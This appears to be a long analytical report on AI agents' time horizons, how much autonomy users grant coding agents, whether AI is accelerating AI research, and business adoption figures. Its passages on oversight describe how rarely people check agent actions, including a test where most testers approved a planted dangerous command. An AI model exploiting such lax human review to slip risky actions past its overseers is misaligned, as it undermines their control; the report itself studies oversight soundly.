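In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement, which is consistent with METR's test results. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

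### What 80% success requires

Few employers would tolerate a person who failed half the time, so researchers often also give an 80% horizon. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of a task. The probability of success is then

p = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours. For 90% success, the limit falls to 4.1 hours, and for 99% to about 23 minutes.

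METR's own 80% horizons are shorter than this. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Kwa and colleagues, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays those for GPT-5. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 uses METR's first estimate, whose 50% horizon is a little above the 12 hours Cotra gives.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
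| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Within each half, the risk of failure is constant over the course of a task, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Across all tasks, however, the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is only 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The ratio is lower because the agent fails many short tasks of the harder kind but still completes many long tasks of the easier kind.

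Faulty tasks have a similar effect. If errors in the instructions or scoring make 10% of tasks impossible, the ratio falls from 0.32 to 0.20, even if the risk is constant on all the others.

If agents failed at random, the remedy would be to give them shorter tasks. But if failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work, an employer gains more from learning which kinds, because an agent might reliably do some day-long jobs while failing at certain half-hour ones.

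The ratios in the table range from 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet down to 0.07 for Opus 4.6. These ratios turn a 50% horizon of 27 hours into an 80% horizon of between about two and seven hours, instead of 8.7.

### Are horizons at work tens of times shorter?

Naam argues against METR's graph by comparing companies' records directly with benchmarks. He converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, into time horizons like METR's. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's records show for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable model on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 177 times Google's figure and 133 times OpenAI's, which would put the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records at about 12 minutes.

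Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work. He argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He also responds to the objections that ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks in the records may have been impossible.

The objection to ECI is serious. METR's 27 hours is for *50%* success, so a conversion that gives nearly the same length at 80% probably overestimates the horizon. If the 80% horizon were two to seven hours, it would be 10 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Lewis's objection about units also applies, since any formula that converts index points into hours has to assume how much each point is worth.

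If Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, that could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best model from any company with what OpenAI's staff used. It cannot explain the 33-fold gap, which compares the same models. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's.

Impossible tasks matter more at the 80% success threshold than at the 50% one. If over a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible, agents could never reach 80% success, however short the tasks. To estimate the size of this effect, the table below fits a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale.

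| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but both are far shorter than any task in the table. If 15% of the October tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 33 minutes. That would halve Naam's ratio but still leave a large gap.

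At 50% success, METR's figure of 27 hours is about twelve times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, but the two are not directly comparable. METR uses the time a newcomer to the code would need, whereas OpenAI estimated its times and may have had in mind researchers who know their own code. If such researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as METR found with its own code, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take them 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. Familiarity probably helps more with METR's code than in most work, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap elsewhere.

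Success also means something different in the METR and OpenAI data. METR's agents have to finish alone. A researcher at OpenAI may step in only to speed up an agent, and the task then no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have finished it. The ratio of the two horizons is therefore a poor measure of how much benchmarks overstate agents' ability to do real work. Naam is right that METR's hours do not translate directly into hours of real work, but much of the size of his largest ratios comes from the conversion and the choice of an 80% success threshold.

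Growth within each record is more informative, if the tasks stay similar. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The implied 80% horizon grew more slowly, doubling about every 19 months. If both rates continued, agents at OpenAI would finish day-long tasks half the time by the summer of 2027, but would not finish them 80% of the time until 2034. The data come from only two months and the mix of tasks changed, so they cannot support a forecast. Still, the 2027 date would be consistent with a fast transition, while the 2034 date would rule one out unless firms can use agents that often fail.

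Whether an agent saves time on real work depends on how long people take to check its output. Urwin cites a Workday study in which 85% of participants saved up to seven hours a week with AI, but checking and correcting its output took up 37% of the time saved. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and they must redo it from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes one hour, an agent that succeeds half the time reduces the average to five hours. If checking takes four hours, the same agent saves no time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves only 2.4 hours.

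## How much people let agents do alone

An agent that could finish a day's work alone will still stop every few minutes if its user wants to approve each step. Benchmarks measure what agents can do without help, so evidence of what people allow has to come from ordinary use. Researchers have mainly measured how long an agent works before it stops or a person steps in, how often its actions run without manual approval, how often people interrupt it, and how many steps it takes between interventions.

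Most measures of how much people let agents do alone are low. In Anthropic's records of its coding agent, half of all stretches of work lasted about 45 seconds or less. But the longest stretches have become longer. Many people also approve requests so automatically that their agents have more freedom than you would expect from their settings.

### Matched requests at Perplexity

Some of the highest figures come from jeremyzyang's comparison of Perplexity's agent and assistant on nearly identical requests from the same users. The agent worked alone for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the assistant. The researchers estimate that the agent cut the average time for a task from 269 minutes to 36.

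To calculate the 269 minutes, the researchers sorted the agent's logged actions into searches, which the assistant could also have done, and actions that a person with only the assistant would have to do by hand. They estimated how long an experienced person would need for each manual action and added up the times. The 36 minutes is the agent's 26 minutes plus the 10 minutes the researchers assumed a person would spend on oversight.

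The agent would save time even if the manual actions took a seventh as long as estimated, or if oversight took about four hours. But the estimate of human time is based on the agent's own actions, so any detour that a person would avoid adds to the time the agent appears to save. Detours probably explain only part of the saving, because jeremyzyang reports similar results when a language model estimated the human time from the users' requests.

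Perplexity also has an interest in the result. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for the company, which supplied the data and makes both products. The article calls the matching method sound but is more sceptical of the finding that users were dissatisfied with 1.3% of requests to the agent and 2.9% of requests to the assistant. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, so someone who accepted a polished report containing a wrong figure would count as satisfied.

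If the time estimates are right, the average session did work that would take a skilled person more than half a day. That is not far from the full day of work between interventions that a fast transition requires. But a few very long sessions may have raised the average, and the agent often paused to consult the user. Users stopped the agent in only 3.7% of sessions, about as often as they stopped the assistant (3.4%). jeremyzyang takes this as a sign of trust, although some users may have been doing something else while the agent worked.

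### How long coding agents run

Coding agents usually work alone only briefly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

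Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It also reports that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

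The figures from Anthropic's staff could just as well reflect better models, since the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. METR's 50% time horizon for that model, about five hours, also doesn't establish that agents can handle more autonomy than users give them. Anthropic warns against comparing it directly with how long an agent runs. A user who checks on the agent after ten minutes may be giving it about as much autonomy as its abilities justify.

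Other records show a similar pattern. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) reports a median of one minute for Claude Code sessions at companies that use Jellyfish's software, and 94 minutes for the longest 0.1%. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. The longest 0.1% of turns in those sessions lasted almost an hour or more.

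Running time can overstate or understate how much people let agents do alone. jellyfishresearch found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automatic tests and other checks to finish. A faster model shortens turns even if people delegate just as much.

One way to measure how much agents do alone is to count the actions they take per instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Novices at a task got about five actions per instruction and experts about twelve. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The analysis leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic says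 are a substantial share of use, so it understates how much agents do alone.

### How supervision changes with experience

People who have used Claude Code more tend to approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt it more. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every step.

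Part of the difference may come from who keeps using the product. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start.

Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in another 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had stopped. Developers kept only 59% of the agents' code in their saved changes.

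The same developers nevertheless let agents write more of their code. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. Per line, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities as code that people wrote themselves. Some of this growth in autonomy may therefore be more than a careful employer would allow.

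### Approvals without much checking

Requiring people to approve each action does not ensure that they check it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

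In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, the organisers replaced one approval request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

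Independent research also suggests that people check actions less carefully than code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Yet a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

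*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. It recommends measuring how quickly reviewers approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice mistakes planted as a test.

Approval figures will also become harder to compare over time. In August 2026, when a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks switched off, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several plans. Under this setting, a program reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. If the share of automatic approvals now rises, the new default will explain some of the increase, even if people trust agents no more than before.

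### Who still plans and checks

Experienced programmers kept tight control of agents in 2025. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. Nine of those observed worked in their own field and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three had unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead on the code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

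Eleven of the 13 also controlled the design, usually by writing a plan or revising the agent's draft. Survey respondents said they changed agents' code about half the time on average. People may check more carefully when a researcher is watching, but the survey respondents came from AI-related projects on GitHub, so they were probably keener on agents than most programmers.

Records of finished work suggest that people often accept what an agent produces without changing it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) analysed 9,427 agent pull requests made up to August 2025 and found that developers accepted about 74% without modification. Those pull requests may have needed no changes, or nobody may have read them closely. Occasional contributors were more likely than a project's main developers to merge an agent's work without running any automated tests.

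In other kinds of business use, the people who build agents often limit their autonomy in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 agent systems in use or on trial, in fields including finance and healthcare. Of the 60 systems with answers on this point, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed for the paper, 16 gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks.

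One of these agents helps doctors get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. It does each task alone but cannot change their order or choose a different goal. The survey ended in October 2025, before Anthropic released Cowork, so its results are weak evidence about the office agents that firms can buy now.

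### What checking costs

Each check takes up a person's time, but waiting longer between checks gives mistakes more time to spread. Suppose a check takes c minutes and the agent makes a mistake every m minutes on average. Fixing a mistake takes a person as long as the agent has worked since making it. If the person checks every T minutes, the agent will have worked for T/2 minutes after a typical mistake. For each minute of the agent's work, the person then spends c/T minutes on checking and T/(2m) minutes on repairs. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

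T = √(2cm)

If each check takes five minutes and the agent makes one mistake every ten hours, the best interval between checks is 77 minutes, and supervision takes 7.7 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. If the agent made a tenth as many mistakes, the best interval would be about four hours, and supervision would take 2.4 minutes per hour. A tenfold gain in reliability therefore only roughly triples the time an agent should work alone.

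If each check took 20 minutes instead of five, the best interval between checks would double to 155 minutes, and the time spent on supervision would also double. So people may leave an agent alone for longer because its work is slow to check, even if they don't trust it more.

People supervising agents also miss mistakes and get tired. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. A November 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, cited by PPC Land, found that agents were much faster than people, but that automating work with AI could slow people down by 17.7% once checking time was included. By contrast, the researchers who reported an 87% saving at Perplexity assumed a fixed ten minutes of oversight.

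The formula does not work for mistakes that nobody can undo, since a person has to catch those before the agent acts. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A firm could in principle require approval for only those actions, about one in 125, and let the rest run. But a harmless-looking error in a spreadsheet may later cause a payment that the firm cannot recover.

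Responsibility for the outcome also limits how much autonomy people give agents. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less agent autonomy in work where they were responsible for the result. Pan and colleagues found that firms required human approval at critical steps when agents served outside customers. A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, but the firm is still responsible for the ones it makes.

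Automatic tests allow more autonomy because they find many mistakes without taking up a person's time. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic tests. AI agents used in insurance got feedback only when the insurer lost money or patients had to wait for approval. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust in those fields. Software accounted for nearly half of agent actions on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

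Better products could also lead people to give agents more autonomy, even without better models. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, over half of the answers were firm limits, a clear view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo its actions. Companies can build all of these around existing models.

### Which trends would support each side

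The case for a fast transition would be stronger if typical turns got longer, not just the longest ones, and if people corrected agents less often and let them make more of the decisions about what to do. The flat median turn length in Claude Code is weaker evidence for a slow transition than it seems, because the number of users was growing quickly and new users give agents less freedom. Following the same people for a year would show whether each was delegating more.

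Evidence from outside software would be even more useful. The longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model has grown roughly fivefold since Pan and colleagues finished their survey. If someone repeats the survey and most business agents still stop within ten steps, better models will have done little to loosen supervision, as people who expect a slow transition predict. If agents in finance or healthcare typically work through hundreds of steps, and reviewers still catch mistakes planted to test them, checking is a much smaller obstacle than those people think.

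## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If agents help researchers build better agents, future progress will be faster than past rates suggest. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best public models would reach a one-month time horizon in about nine and a half months. If AI research ran twice as fast from now on, they would get there in under five months. But the recent trend may already include some of this effect. Horizons used to double every seven months, and AI's help with research is one possible reason they now double faster. Adding that help to a forecast based on the recent trend could therefore count it twice.

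*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that keeps getting faster even if companies add no researchers or chips. AI could double the pace of research once without causing this kind of acceleration.

### The limit set by slow work

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and agents make 80 of those hours ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours and is 3.6 times faster. If agents became ten times faster again, the project would take 20.8 hours, which is only 4.8 times faster than without agents.

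| Share of the work that agents speed up | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Limit, however fast the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Extending agents' help from 80% of the work to 95% speeds up a project more than making them ten times faster at what they already do. The slow work also takes up a growing share of people's time. In the example, the unchanged 20 hours go from 20% of the project to 71%.

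Part of what slows AI research is waiting for experiments to run. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the hardware still limits how quickly the run finishes. This delay matters less when researchers can work on something else while they wait.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's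 internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

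Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks that explanation no longer works when unreleased internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It is much less confident in its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

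Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz says they include the analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says they also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. The public evidence is therefore much better on how fast Anthropic's models improved than on why. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

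Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speed-up from AI as a threshold. The public version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speed-up above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, so its estimate is too imprecise to show whether the speed-up has reached two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

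### What a doubling would require of researchers

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than two times. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. If each has contributed half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If methods contributed two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in methods.

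Better methods in turn come from both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The estimate rises to about ten times as much because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

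The match is less reassuring than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR's own trial with programmers had shown this difficulty.

A tenfold gain would also require AI to speed up nearly all of researchers' work. If a tenth of that work stayed at its old speed, even infinitely fast agents could only just produce the gain. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September report, in which people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic's agents may do better, though, and people can save time on tasks they still supervise. Either AI has already sped up nearly everything Anthropic's researchers do, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate, or more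 of it comes from something other than AI.

### Google's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

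The 88% includes every change that needed any human help, so it is compatible with either a small or a huge saving of human time. Suppose all changes used to take people the same time. If the 88% still take that long and the rest take none, people get through the work 1.14 times as fast. If agents have also cut the human time on each of the 88% by nine tenths, the work goes about 11 times as fast. The steady index is more informative because it tracks the quality of the models themselves.

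On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October finding. He said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in quick succession. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps with design, tuning, training data and debugging, but notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

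Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace. AI may have supplied that extra effort, making it a major factor in the gains even though they came no faster. A company can also release models more often without progressing faster, by dividing the same improvement among more of them. The situation may also have changed between the two accounts, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement in the interview that would show an acceleration.

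### OpenAI's agents and experiments

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and by its own measurements it has met that goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would set its own research questions and need less human supervision (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

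OpenAI also found that until June 2026, its agents ran for less time in total than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI counted all running time, including time spent on bad ideas, but Kahn describes the result as more than three days of research output for each human day.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power also grew a lot over this period, so agents may account for only part of the increase. Troubleshooting provides more direct evidence. Fewer researchers now ask for help in one of the main internal support channels, and a team that used to hold regular sessions for people with broken experiments has stopped. But high-level planning still made up a minimal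 share of agents' output.

OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures suggest. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. An episode in August suggests that chips were already scarce. New security rules cut computing power for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's Astra models by 59% in a week, and increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. If researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, writing experiments faster would mainly have made the queue longer.

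### Choosing better experiments

One way around a shortage of chips is to waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested chose each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, did the programming. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

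Efficiency was scored by comparing the computing time that a model and an expert needed to reach the same result, so a model that took 20 hours when the expert took 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a person. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

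Improvement in the quality of the final results did not speed up in the same way, and quality doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Efficiency can rise much faster than quality because progress on a task usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that always scores about 5% higher than the expert reaches 100 after 20 hours, which makes it twice as efficient.

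Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that people are still ahead. The lack of new ideas may matter more in the future, since the trend could slow if further gains depend on them. The transcripts did show one advantage for the strongest experts, who measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

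The tasks are also easier to score than most research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though the drop is uncertain with so few tasks. The model is also given the problem, so the test does not measure skill at deciding what is worth studying. Researchers often disagree about that, which makes the skill hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 choices between pairs of safety research proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

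### Whether the findings conflict

| Evidence | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Growth of a capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 with all developers | Most of the evidence about the cause is secret |
| Google DeepMind, October | Growth of its own capability index | Steady | Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without AI |
| OpenAI, September | Agents' running time and number of experiments | Both rising | More activity may not mean more progress |
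| Jaffe and Sherburn | Computing time needed to match experts | Best model 2.3 times as efficient | Small tasks with clear scores |

Only METR and Google measured the pace of progress itself, and they reached different results for different companies. Anthropic may have sped up while Google did not, or the two indexes may weight different skills. OpenAI's figures and TasteVal are consistent with either result, because agents can do more work and choose experiments better while shortages elsewhere slow overall progress. There is strong evidence that AI now does a lot of useful research work, but the evidence that it has roughly doubled the pace of progress comes mainly from one company and is much less certain.

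A doubling would still not prove that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the process to sustain itself, each one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required. They consider the calculation rough, partly because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also see signs that the gain per point is rising, and they made the estimate in September, before METR published its assessment.

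Faster AI research may also do less for other knowledge work than people who predict rapid progress expect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. AI could keep getting better at narrow tasks while its broad capabilities improved slowly. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it cannot show whether agents that handle insurance claims or plan lessons are also improving twice as fast.

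AI companies already hold much of the data that would settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three things above all:

- how quickly their training methods are becoming more efficient
- how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running agents
- what share of technical advances AI produced

The first would separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more chips. The second would show whether computing power is becoming the bottleneck, and the third would help establish how much of the progress AI caused. It would also help if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored their internal models on one shared index and reported when each model was finished, because release dates depend on marketing and safety checks as well as research.

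A company could test more directly whether AI is causing the acceleration by giving some research teams, chosen at random, only year-old models for two months. If those teams had the same computing power as the rest and found nearly as many improvements, AI would be a minor cause. Few companies would volunteer, since the experiment would slow their research most if AI is speeding it up.

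## How quickly firms are adopting AI, and what shows in output and jobs

About a quarter of US firms now use AI, up from about a sixth in November 2025, but most workers who use it do so for a small part of the week. Its effects on national output and total employment are still hard to detect. The clearest change is that employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

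### Why estimates range from a quarter to nine tenths

The most representative figure for American firms comes from the Census Bureau, which asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives recent results for all firms, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks them down by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees.

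*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results with one survey of workers and one of executives, and TechInformed summarises why they differ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) covers a McKinsey survey and payment data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending.

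| Share | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | US firms | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| 40.7% | US firms with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | Willison |
| 32% | US firms, weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| About 41% | US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | Allen |
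| 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | Benaich |
| 69% | Firms in four countries, according to their executives | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| 78% | US labour force employed at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | TechInformed |
| Nearly 90% | People who say their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Benaich |

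Much of the spread in estimates of AI adoption comes from whether they count firms or workers. In a hypothetical town with ten firms, one has 410 employees and the others have ten each. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its employees use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 82% of workers work at a firm that uses it, and 41% of workers use it themselves.

Adoption estimates also depend on which businesses are sampled. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to report that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but those data cover only the businesses in Ramp's sample.

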